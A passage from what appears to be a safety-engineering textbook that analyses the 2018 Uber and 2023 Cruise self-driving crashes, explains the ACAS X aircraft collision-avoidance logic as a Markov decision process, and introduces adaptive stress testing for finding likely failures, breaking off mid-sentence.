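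*a* = *v*² / (2*d*) = 20² / (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 metres per second squared,

well under half of the 7 that Uber allowed its software to use. The planner would not have needed to know whether the object was a person, a bicycle or a shopping trolley.

A cautious planner would still have needed Herzberg's earlier positions. Without them, it would have to brake for every car and cyclist in the next lane, since any of them could swerve, and it would rarely overtake. Even with a good track, it would sometimes stop for nothing. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites the journalist Timothy Lee, who says more cautious software makes the ride safer but less comfortable, because the car brakes needlessly more often. It also reports that two anonymous sources at Uber claimed the company had made emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified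 objects.

If hitting someone is 100 times as bad as a needless slowdown, as in the first row of the roundabout table, the car should slow whenever the probability of a person crossing exceeds about 1%. The software could not settle on a class for four seconds, so it had no grounds for assigning a probability below that.

### One second of suppressed action

The software finally placed Herzberg in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the driver took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve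 violently for no reason.

After that second, the software applied the maximum permitted braking only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

These rules left little room for hard braking. An emergency was defined as a situation in which the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, and a second later the car would be even closer, so hard braking could follow only if the object had moved in the meantime or the software had revised its estimate. For a person walking steadily into the car's path, the likely outcome was an alert and a gentle slowdown, which is what happened.

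The suppression was only part of the problem. The speeds in the NTSB's timeline put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. If it had started braking at once, within its own limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up. Under the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties of mph. The lower speed might have saved her life, but a car that had kept its track of her could have avoided hitting her.

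The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the crash. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, staged the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

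### The safety driver and the company

Uber relied mainly on the safety driver in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. The software did not warn the driver when it suppressed braking, and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

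The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this ranking inexplicable because the NTSB's own report treats loss of vigilance as a predictable result of the job. The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. Research the NTSB cited shows that people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and get worse as it becomes more reliable.

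Green's objection is good if the purpose of naming a cause is to prevent the next crash, because a replacement driver would have had the same task. But the driver did more than let her attention drift, and a colleague who was only daydreaming might have looked up sooner.

The organisational failures began well before the drive. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the driver-facing cameras, but they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore had operational data on this hazard but did not do enough about it.

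### Could Uber have found the hazard beforehand?

Uber had an environment model in the form of detailed maps, which recorded lane markings, kerbs, signals and buildings. The NTSB treats the mapped routes as the geographical part of the operational design domain. The maps contained fixed objects, while the software's assumptions about people were in the rules that gave each class of object its goals. A written list of what pedestrians do on city roads would have included crossing between junctions, and comparing the list with those rules would have shown that they did not allow for such crossings.

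The site's layout suggested that pedestrians might cross there. The central reservation between the two carriageways had brick paving that looked like a footpath. It also had four signs telling pedestrians not to cross, which a city usually puts up only where people are tempted to.

Records of ordinary encounters were more useful evidence than crash records would have been. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained its drivers for this, using motorised dummies. By contrast, the NTSB found no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch of road in the previous ten years. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, none of which involved a car hitting a pedestrian. Records of ordinary encounters would later matter in the investigations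 of Waymo's robotaxis too.

Hindsight makes these flaws look easier to find than they were, because investigators knew which pedestrian, which stretch of road and which lines of software to examine. Before the crash, the handling of people crossing between junctions was one of many known limitations of an unfinished system, and an engineer could reasonably have assumed that the safety driver would cover it. Hindsight matters less for the missing goal, because Uber had already recognised the danger when it trained its drivers. The discarded tracks were harder to foresee, because listing "pedestrian outside a crosswalk" in an environment model does not lead an analyst to ask what happens to an object's history when its class changes. To find that flaw, someone would have had to apply a guide word such as "no" to the tracking function, or search the driving logs for objects whose labels kept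 changing.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, stop suppressing braking, and brake to reduce the severity of an impact. Uber also moved its own radars to another frequency and then left the Volvo system on. When Uber ran the crash data through the new software, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is limited evidence, because Uber ran the test itself on the case its engineers had studied most closely. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, which gives the car more time to check what it has detected.

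Uber has since sold the division to another developer, and the NTSB closed its recommendation on the division's safety management in April 2024, according to the agency's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### San Francisco: a belief that went wrong on impact

In 2019 the NTSB wrote that every production car on public roads still needed a person to watch the road or be ready to take over. In 2021 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began offering rides in driverless cars in San Francisco. When one of them hit a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, nobody in the car could correct its next decision.

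The most detailed public account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, together with a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A woman had started to cross at a junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car was waiting at the lights next to a Nissan with a human driver, and both cars moved off when the lights changed. The woman crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

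Until then the Cruise software had performed much better than Uber's. It had classified the woman as a pedestrian and begun tracking her 38.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. That second collision happened at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive. The car stopped, then moved forward to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

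### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software was designed to estimate how severe the collision was and then choose how to stop, using the type of object as one input. It classified objects as either large objects, such as motor vehicles, or vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, and treated anything it could not classify as a vulnerable road user. This was a safer default than that of Uber's software, which assumed an unidentified object was stationary and considered it only if it was already in the car's path.

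Another input was which side of the car had taken the impact. Cruise said in a public statement that the car had registered a side impact when the collision was frontal. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found the software had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. As a result, the car kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

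Exponent's published text does not show the full rule connecting a side impact to pulling over, because Cruise redacted much of it. Presumably, the reasoning was that a person hit by the side of a passing car ends up beside it, while a person hit by the front may end up underneath. Pulling over was a safety measure meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", in this case a position away from moving traffic, where other cars were less likely to hit it.

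In a table like the delivery robot's, the worst outcomes by far would occur when the car pulls over with a person underneath, whether or not the software registers her. Staying put with nobody underneath blocks a lane and risks another collision. If the first mistake is again treated as 100 times as bad as the second, the car should stay put unless the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1%. An estimate that low is not justified when the car has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate her. Her disappearance from the sensor data is poor evidence that she is clear of the car, since she could be somewhere the sensors cover badly.

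A remote operator might have stopped the car, but there was very little time. According to Fortune (2024), the car had already recorded a side collision and begun to pull over by the time Cruise's remote staff were involved. An internal investigation could not establish exactly what the staff saw. According to a Cruise employee's notes from interviews with them, one operator recalled the woman being flung onto the bonnet, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over.

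Exponent concluded that it could not assign a single root cause, because the crash involved two cars, a pedestrian and their surroundings. It also said it had not had time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Stanford CIS (2024) criticises the heavy redactions and points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The three errors still seem credible, because Exponent was reporting failures in its own client's product. The redactions are a bigger problem for judging whether the protocol was reasonable, because they hide the conditions under which it made the car pull over.

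### Was this hazard in anyone's records?

Cruise could not have found the problem directly from its earlier mileage. The company described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. If a fleet covers *n* miles without a certain event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile, at 95% confidence. For five million miles, that is one pedestrian injury every 1.7 million miles. Cases in which the pedestrian ends up under the car would be rarer still, and they would appear in the data only after someone had been hurt.

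The complaints that Cruise did receive might even have misled an analyst looking for hazards. Smart Cities Dive lists many from summer 2022 onwards, including cars stranded in the street and cars that got in the way of emergency vehicles. The analyst would have found cars stopping in bad places, which is a reason to make them pull over more readily.

Another company's crash provided a better warning. The NTSB's 2019 report records that the impact in Tempe pushed Herzberg under the Uber car, which carried her along, and she came to rest 75 feet (23 metres) further on. The report had been public for almost four years when the Cruise car moved off with a woman beneath it. An analyst compiling an environment model for the moments after a collision could have found the entry "person under the car" in it, or simply thought of it. The objection about hindsight has some force here too, because most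 people read the report for its account of late braking.

Such a model has to continue past the point where most safety analyses stop. Cruise had published a scale that ranks how well a car can still drive after a malfunction. Its five degraded states range from a minor fault that can wait until the end of the day to a total loss of self-driving, in which the car stops in its lane. The car in San Francisco was in none of these states before the crash and was able to pull over. The protocol also needed to check whether the space around and beneath the car was clear, and to keep the car still until it had done so.

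### What Cruise's managers did afterwards

The best-documented organisational failures at Cruise came after the injury. At first, staff were mistaken about what the car had done. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had moved again. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators later that day.

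In those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the whole incident, but did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of them, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive its regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on correcting early news reports, which had left out the Nissan. The law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, so its view of the company's intentions deserves some caution.

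California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and a federal safety recall followed. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, as Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The NTSB traced Uber's technical flaws to an organisation without a safety department or proper risk assessment. The scope of Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise excluded the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes. The law firm's report offers no comparable explanation of how a protocol that could move a car with a person underneath it passed Cruise's own reviews.

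## Aircraft collision avoidance: choosing an advisory when positions are uncertain

Uber suppressed its car's emergency braking for a second because it feared false alarms. The designers of collision warnings for airliners must also weigh missed dangers against needless alerts. For the newest of these systems, they assign a numerical penalty to each error and have a computer work out the best advice for every situation in its model.

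Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Congress made compulsory after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. It operates in about the last minute before a possible collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft, called the intruder. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews TCAS and its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory led much of the work on ACAS X for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

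### Noisy positions, slow pilots and needless alerts

TCAS locates an intruder by sending a radio signal to its transponder and timing the reply. This measures distance well but direction badly. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues model the error in direction as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*. At a distance of five nautical miles, a 10-degree error shifts the intruder's estimated position sideways by almost 0.9 nautical miles (1.6 kilometres). The altitude reading comes in steps of 25 feet, and the altimeter can also have a constant error throughout the encounter. Averaging several readings would not remove that error, just as a second scan did not help the car detect the cyclist hidden by a van.

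The pilots are another source of uncertainty. The TCAS rules assume that pilots respond after five seconds and then accelerate up or down at 0.25 g, but radar records show wide variation in both the delay and the strength of the response. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The second crew obeyed, but the first followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the first crew was not complying and telling the second to climb.

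Most alerts are already needless, so issuing more is not a solution. In US records, more than 80% of TCAS advisories occur during normal, safe operations. About half involve aircraft that pass 500 feet apart vertically in visual conditions, as their pilots intend. Needless advisories distract pilots and may lead them to distrust later ones. An avoidance manoeuvre can also take one of the two aircraft towards a third.

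TCAS chooses an advisory by projecting both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they would come too close too soon, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then selects the gentlest advisory in that direction that still keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Many other if-then rules compensate for sensor noise and unexpected manoeuvres, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one rule will affect the rest. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

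### Generating encounters from radar records

To test a collision avoidance system, engineers need many dangerous encounters, but these are rare in real traffic. They therefore build an encounter model, a probability model of how aircraft behave near one another. The US model used for ACAS X comes from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Analysts searched the tracks for encounters, extracted the relevant variables, and fitted a probability distribution to them.

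The model consists of two Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows showing which variables influence which others, along with the probabilities of each variable's values given the variables that influence it. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so the probabilities for airspeed depend on altitude. One network describes how an encounter starts. The other, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives the probabilities for the next turn rate, vertical rate and airspeed given the current situation.

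To generate a synthetic encounter, the computer might first draw an altitude, then an airspeed from the distribution for that altitude, and so on until both aircraft have a complete starting state. It then uses the dynamic network to draw the changes for the next time step, moves both aircraft, and repeats these steps until the encounter ends. Instructions from air traffic control often make the movements of two aircraft depend on each other, so the model generates both paths jointly for aircraft under air traffic control. It generates each path separately for aircraft flying visually without such instructions.

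Engineers then count the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be actual collisions. Near mid-air collisions can still be so rare that estimating their probability accurately would take billions of simulations. Engineers reduce the number of simulations with importance sampling, which generates dangerous encounters more often and gives each one less weight in the result.

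Designers use the encounter model mainly to test the advice. To compute the advice, they use a much simpler model of motion, in which the intruder accelerates up or down at random. Simulations therefore test the advice on aircraft that behave differently from those assumed when computing it. But the encounter model can only be as good as the records it is built from. There may be too few records for new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, and designers then have to rely on expert judgement.

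### A decision problem with costs

ACAS X treats collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, describe a prototype from 2011 that shows each part of it:

- A *state* describes the situation at one moment. It includes the intruder's relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical rates, the current advisory, whether the pilots are following it, and the time until the aircraft come close horizontally.
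- An *action* is a choice open to the system, such as advising a climb, advising a descent, strengthening or reversing an earlier advisory, or giving no advice.
- A *transition probability* is the chance of reaching a particular state one second later, given the present state and the action.
- A *cost* is a penalty for an action or an outcome. A near-collision costs 1, a first alert 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthened advisory 0.009.

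The aim is to choose the actions with the lowest expected total cost. Let *J*ₖ(*s*, *a*) be the expected cost of taking action *a* in state *s* with *k* seconds left, and then making the best choices from there on. It satisfies

*J*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × min *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′, *a*′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′ and the minimum over all actions *a*′ available there. In words, the cost of an action is its immediate cost *C* plus the average cost of the states it may lead to. Each of these states counts in proportion to its probability *T*, on the assumption that the system makes the best choice when it gets there. With no time left, the cost is 1 for a near-collision and 0 otherwise.

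Suppose the system has only one chance to alert, and the penalty is 1 for a near-collision and 0.01 for an alert. If an alert would cut the probability of a near-collision from 0.02 to 0.002, the expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012 with an alert and 0.02 without one, so the system should alert. If an alert would cut the probability from 0.005 to 0.0005, the expected penalty is 0.0105 with an alert and 0.005 without one, so the system should not alert. An alert that cuts the probability by 90% is worth giving only when the probability without it exceeds 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1%.

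With more time, waiting becomes more attractive because the system can still alert later. In the first case, suppose it will be clear in one second whether the danger is 0 or 0.04, with equal probability, and that a late alert is less effective, reducing the danger only from 0.04 to 0.008. If the danger is 0.04, alerting then has a total cost of 0.018. The average cost of waiting is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.009, which is less than the 0.012 for alerting now. However, waiting halves the number of alerts at the expense of doubling the probability of a near-collision, from 0.002 to 0.004.

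The penalty assigned to each alert determines whether that exchange is acceptable. A penalty of 0.01 means the designers would accept 100 alerts to prevent one near-collision. Fewer than one near-collision in ten is an actual collision, so they would accept more than 1,000 alerts to prevent one collision.

### Filling in the table

The computer solves the equation backwards using dynamic programming. It starts with the states at the moment of possible collision, whose costs it already has. From these it calculates the cost of every action one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on, and stores the results in a table with an entry for each combination of state and action. Each step uses only the results of the one before, so the computer never has to list the model's possible flight paths, which outnumber the particles in the universe. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues,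 the calculation took about 10 minutes on a 2012 desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

The designers kept the table small by separating vertical from horizontal movement. The larger version of the 2011 prototype has about 1.75 million vertical states and 730,000 horizontal ones, which would make more than a trillion combinations. Because the advisories affect only vertical movement, the designers could reduce the horizontal situation to a single variable, the time until the aircraft come close horizontally, with a probability for each possible value.

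Some of the resulting advice surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When both aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude and still have some time left, it can be best to wait until it is clearer which will end up higher, because an early alert might send the aircraft the wrong way and require a reversal. In other states, the table gives a climb advisory even though the intruder is above, because there is no longer time to pass below it.

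### Weighing the table by belief

The table gives the costs for an exact state, but the system has only uncertain measurements, so the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Such a process also has *observations*, which are the sensor readings, and a probability for each reading in each state. The system starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over states, and updates it with Bayes' rule as new readings arrive. ACAS X represents this belief as a set of weighted sample states.

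Once a second, ACAS X looks up the costs for the sample states, averages them according to their weights and selects the action with the lowest result:

expected cost of *a* = Σ *b*(*s*) × *J*(*s*, *a*)

where *b*(*s*) is the belief that the state is *s*. Here is an invented example with two possible states, the intruder above or below:

| Action | Cost if above | Cost if below | Expected cost, 60% sure it is above | Expected cost, 90% sure it is above |
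|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise descent | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Advise climb | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The system should wait if the probability that the intruder is above is 60%, and advise a descent if it is 90%. A system that stored only the most likely state, "above", would advise a descent in both cases. The York robot's yes-or-no table has the same weakness. TCAS also uses a single best estimate of the intruder's position, although one of its rules withholds an advisory when that estimate is very uncertain.

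The weighted average is a shortcut because the table's entries assume that the system will know the state exactly from the next second onwards, which can make waiting look better than it is. An exact solution would have to find the best action for every possible belief, which is very hard even for small problems. Temizer and colleagues used approximate methods to solve the problem for unmanned aircraft. Their system could keep the risk of collision low even with sensors that located the intruder poorly, by manoeuvring a little more. The shortcut probably makes an airliner's advisories only slightly worse, because the sensors report every second whatever the system advises, and the system rarely needs to act just to get better information.

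Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer show the calculation in one simulated encounter. Nineteen seconds in, the expected costs were 0.044 for a descent, 0.046 for no advice and 0.055 for a climb, so the prototype advised a descent. The aircraft passed each other with 441 feet of vertical separation. In the same encounter, TCAS advised a descent six seconds after the prototype did, too late to prevent a near-collision.

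ACAS X also adds some penalties during the flight, for example to discourage descents close to the ground. Another penalty enforces an interaction rule for when both aircraft have a collision avoidance system. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The second aircraft's system then adds a large penalty to every advisory that the message forbids. The rule depends on both crews following their advisories, which one crew at Überlingen did not do. Current procedures give an advisory priority over a controller's instructions.

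### Measured gains over TCAS

Holland and colleagues tested TCAS and ACAS X in identical simulated encounters, with the same sensor noise and pilot behaviour. They measured safety by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Over millions of encounters from the US model, the ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, which is 59% lower. Near-collisions caused by the advice itself account for about 1.6 percentage points of the TCAS ratio and 0.8 of the ACAS X ratio.

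To compare alert rates, the team replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded in 21 busy areas around airports. ACAS X issued 59% fewer advisories than TCAS (one passage of the paper gives 50%) and 28% fewer of the disruptive ones that require a climb or descent. It strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS because it starts with gentler ones.

The team adjusted the costs for fifteen months before reaching these results. The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, including ten within 21 seconds in one encounter. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite. By the ninth version, ACAS X issued about two thirds fewer reversals than TCAS. The team changed the costs until experts considered the behaviour acceptable, so the final values are not simply a judgement of how bad each outcome is.

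The gains may be overstated because the developers ran the comparison themselves and took the final figures from the same sets of encounters that guided the tuning. The recorded encounters also came from a programme that collects TCAS alerts, so they can show which of those alerts ACAS X would avoid, but not how often it would alert when TCAS does not. FlightGlobal reports that this will sometimes happen. Simulations from the encounter model do not have this bias, and they also favour the new approach. In half a million simulated encounters, the 2011 prototype alerted in about 13% and TCAS in 47.5%.

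Absolute risk figures vary with the assumptions. Katz and colleagues cite an analysis in which TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots respond. In the 2012 comparison by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the TCAS risk ratio was 8.96%, well over twice the figure from a year later. The ACAS X ratio was 4.80%, about 46% lower than that of TCAS. The paper gives the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but its ratios support the lower figure.

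Katz and colleagues report later tests in real aircraft, with 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests followed by a nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. Flight tests can reveal problems that need fixing, but they include far too few encounters to measure the risk of collision.

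### Standards, airliners and drones

The version for airliners is ACAS Xa, and it has passed the main regulatory steps. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the United Nations civil aviation agency ICAO, added it to the international standards, effective 3 November 2022. In June 2023, the European standards body EUROCAE published a revised technical standard with changes proposed during the first implementations (EUROCAE, 2023). The US counterpart is DO-385A, and manufacturers follow an FAA order, TSO-C219, to build equipment that complies. The standard supplies the logic as computer code, so manufacturers don't have to translate a long list of rules into their own software.

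Europe took longer to allow ACAS Xa in its airspace. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed the necessary rule changes in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024). By April 2025, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) listed TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa as the systems that satisfy the European requirement to carry collision avoidance equipment. Aircraft with either system will fly in the same airspace for a long time, so ACAS Xa uses the same advisories and coordination messages as TCAS.

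Other versions are for aircraft that cannot climb or descend like an airliner. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists ACAS Xu for large drones, ACAS sXu for small drones, and ACAS Xr for helicopters and air taxis. These versions use gentler climbs and descents than ACAS Xa and can also advise turns. The table for turns uses different states, including the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It uses the time until the aircraft come close vertically instead of the time until they come close horizontally.

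Turns also complicate the interaction rule. Vertically, one aircraft should always go up and the other down. But two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn the same way, for example right, while an overtaking aircraft and the one it is passing should turn opposite ways. When paths cross, the best combination is less clear. ACAS Xu therefore uses a second table, computed in a similar way, to select the message to send.

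Drones may also meet gliders and other small aircraft that carry no transponder. Unlike TCAS, ACAS X can use radar and cameras to detect them. For small drones, researchers have proposed defining a near-collision by a smaller zone around the aircraft, because the usual zone reflects the size of aircraft with people aboard.

The helicopter version was still under development when a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025. Katz and colleagues say TCAS performed as intended in that accident, and they see the collision as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

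### When the model is wrong

A table that is optimal for its model can still produce bad advisories in the real world. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer measured how much one assumption matters, the way pilots respond. They computed one table for pilots who always respond exactly five seconds after a first advisory, and two more for pilots who have a one-in-six chance of responding each second, which gives the same average delay.

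The two random models differ in what happens when the advice changes, say from a climb to a descent. In both, pilots switch to the new advisory with a probability of one in four in the first second. In the first model, those who do not switch follow no advice at all. In the second, those who were already climbing keep climbing, which is more dangerous. The researchers tested all three tables, and TCAS, with each kind of pilot. The results are near-collisions per 100,000 encounters:

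| Source of the advice | Pilots with a fixed delay | Random delay, old advice dropped | Random delay, old advice continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table for a fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Table for old advice dropped | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Table for old advice continued | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

The first row supports the objection. The table for a fixed delay works well when pilots respond as its model assumes, but near-collisions rise by 142% with pilots who respond at random and drop old advice. Even then, it leads to about half as many near-collisions as TCAS, which also assumes a fixed delay.

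The table in the second row comes from a model that includes this variation. With fixed-delay pilots, it does almost as well as the first table, and the difference is smaller than the typical error in the estimates. With the other pilots it does much better, but it issues alerts in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%.

The prototype also treats the pilots' response as part of the uncertain state, whereas TCAS needs special rules to account for it. After advising a descent, the prototype compares the aircraft's vertical rate with the rate each possible response would produce, and updates the probability that the pilots are complying. If they don't seem to be, the weighted costs change and a different advisory may become the best one.

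The reply works for the kinds of variation the researchers anticipated. They chose the response probabilities to match average delays of five and three seconds, and they simulated the pilots in their tests with the same three models used to compute the tables. In both random models, a crew that has ignored a first advisory for 15 seconds is as likely to respond in the next second as it was at the start. A real crew that has ignored one that long may be following another instruction, as at Überlingen, and may continue to. Kochenderfer and colleagues say the later ACAS X model allows for a wide variety of delays, which helps more with slow crews than with crews who have decided to do something else.

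In the 2012 tests, ACAS X also issued 38% more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching closely spaced parallel runways, because the designers had not included these approaches in the model. In the model, an intruder might accelerate in any direction, whereas a pilot on a parallel approach intends to fly straight to the other runway. The designers added a mode, ACAS Xo, with its own table. The crew can select it for one aircraft while ACAS Xa continues to protect them against all others.

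Operational records may reveal further gaps. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast details of every resolution advisory, and researchers and regulators collect the broadcasts to look for problems. This is how they learned that most TCAS advisories were unnecessary. But a system that fails to issue a needed advisory broadcasts nothing, so developers also have to look for these failures in simulation. One method they use is adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely ways a system can fail.

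## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching simulations for likely failures

ACAS X cannot prevent every near-collision, so its developers needed examples of encounters in which it fails. A team from NASA, Johns Hopkins University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Stanford looked for them with adaptive stress testing, a method in which a learning program steers a simulation towards failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account.

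The search targeted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment, so an aircraft that passes 150 feet directly above another does not count.

### Why random simulation finds so few failures

The simplest approach is to draw encounters at random from the radar-based encounter model and keep those that end in a near-collision. Lee and colleagues reproduce results from one such simulation of nearly six million encounters. A late version of ACAS Xa, the system for airliners, failed in about one of every 5,700 encounters. Collecting 100 failures at that rate would require simulating more than half a million encounters.

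In the same exercise, ACAS Xa had about 20% fewer near-collisions than TCAS, a much smaller reduction than the 59% the developers measured in 2013 with an earlier version. In a different set of 100,000 encounters, the reduction was 54%, so the percentage depends heavily on which encounters the engineers choose.

Random simulation is slow to find near-collisions because each run starts from scratch, even if the previous one came within 200 feet of a failure. A near-collision usually requires several manoeuvres at particular moments in an encounter lasting up to 50 seconds. Lee and colleagues compared random sampling with their own search, using the same 100 starting situations and the same computing time on a laptop. Random sampling found no near-collisions at any of the time limits they tried, while the search found more the longer it ran.

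### Steering the environment towards a failure

The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program, so the team could not read its internal state. Adaptive stress testing treats the whole simulator as a black box. The search only needs to reset the simulator, advance it by one second and check whether the encounter is over. After each step, the simulator returns the likelihood of what just happened, whether there was a near-collision, and how close the aircraft came.

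In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Engineers normally use it to train the system that makes the decisions, but here the learning program controls the environment, and its reward is highest when ACAS X fails. Its actions are the disturbances, or random events in the simulation. In other applications these might be gusts of wind or the movements of pedestrians. In the ACAS X experiments they were the pilots' own changes of speed, turn rate and climb rate. Once a pilot began to follow an advisory, the advisory determined the climb or descent, but the search could still vary the speed and turns.

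The search selects each disturbance by choosing a seed, the number that initialises the simulator's random number generator. The same seed in the same situation always produces the same disturbance, so a list of seeds, one for each second, describes an entire encounter. To return to an earlier moment, the program resets the simulator and replays the list up to that point, which works even though the state of ACAS X is hidden.

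#### A reward for likely failures

Almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. Another car can always swerve into a driver's lane at the last moment. The search therefore has to find failures that are also likely, and its reward has three parts:

- At every step before the end, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is close to zero for an ordinary manoeuvre and strongly negative for a rare one.
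- If the encounter ends in a near-collision, the program adds a fixed reward, which can be zero.
- If it ends without one, the program subtracts the miss distance, the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, but reinforcement learning maximises a sum. Logarithms solve this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Here are three invented paths of three steps each, with a fixed reward of zero for a failure:

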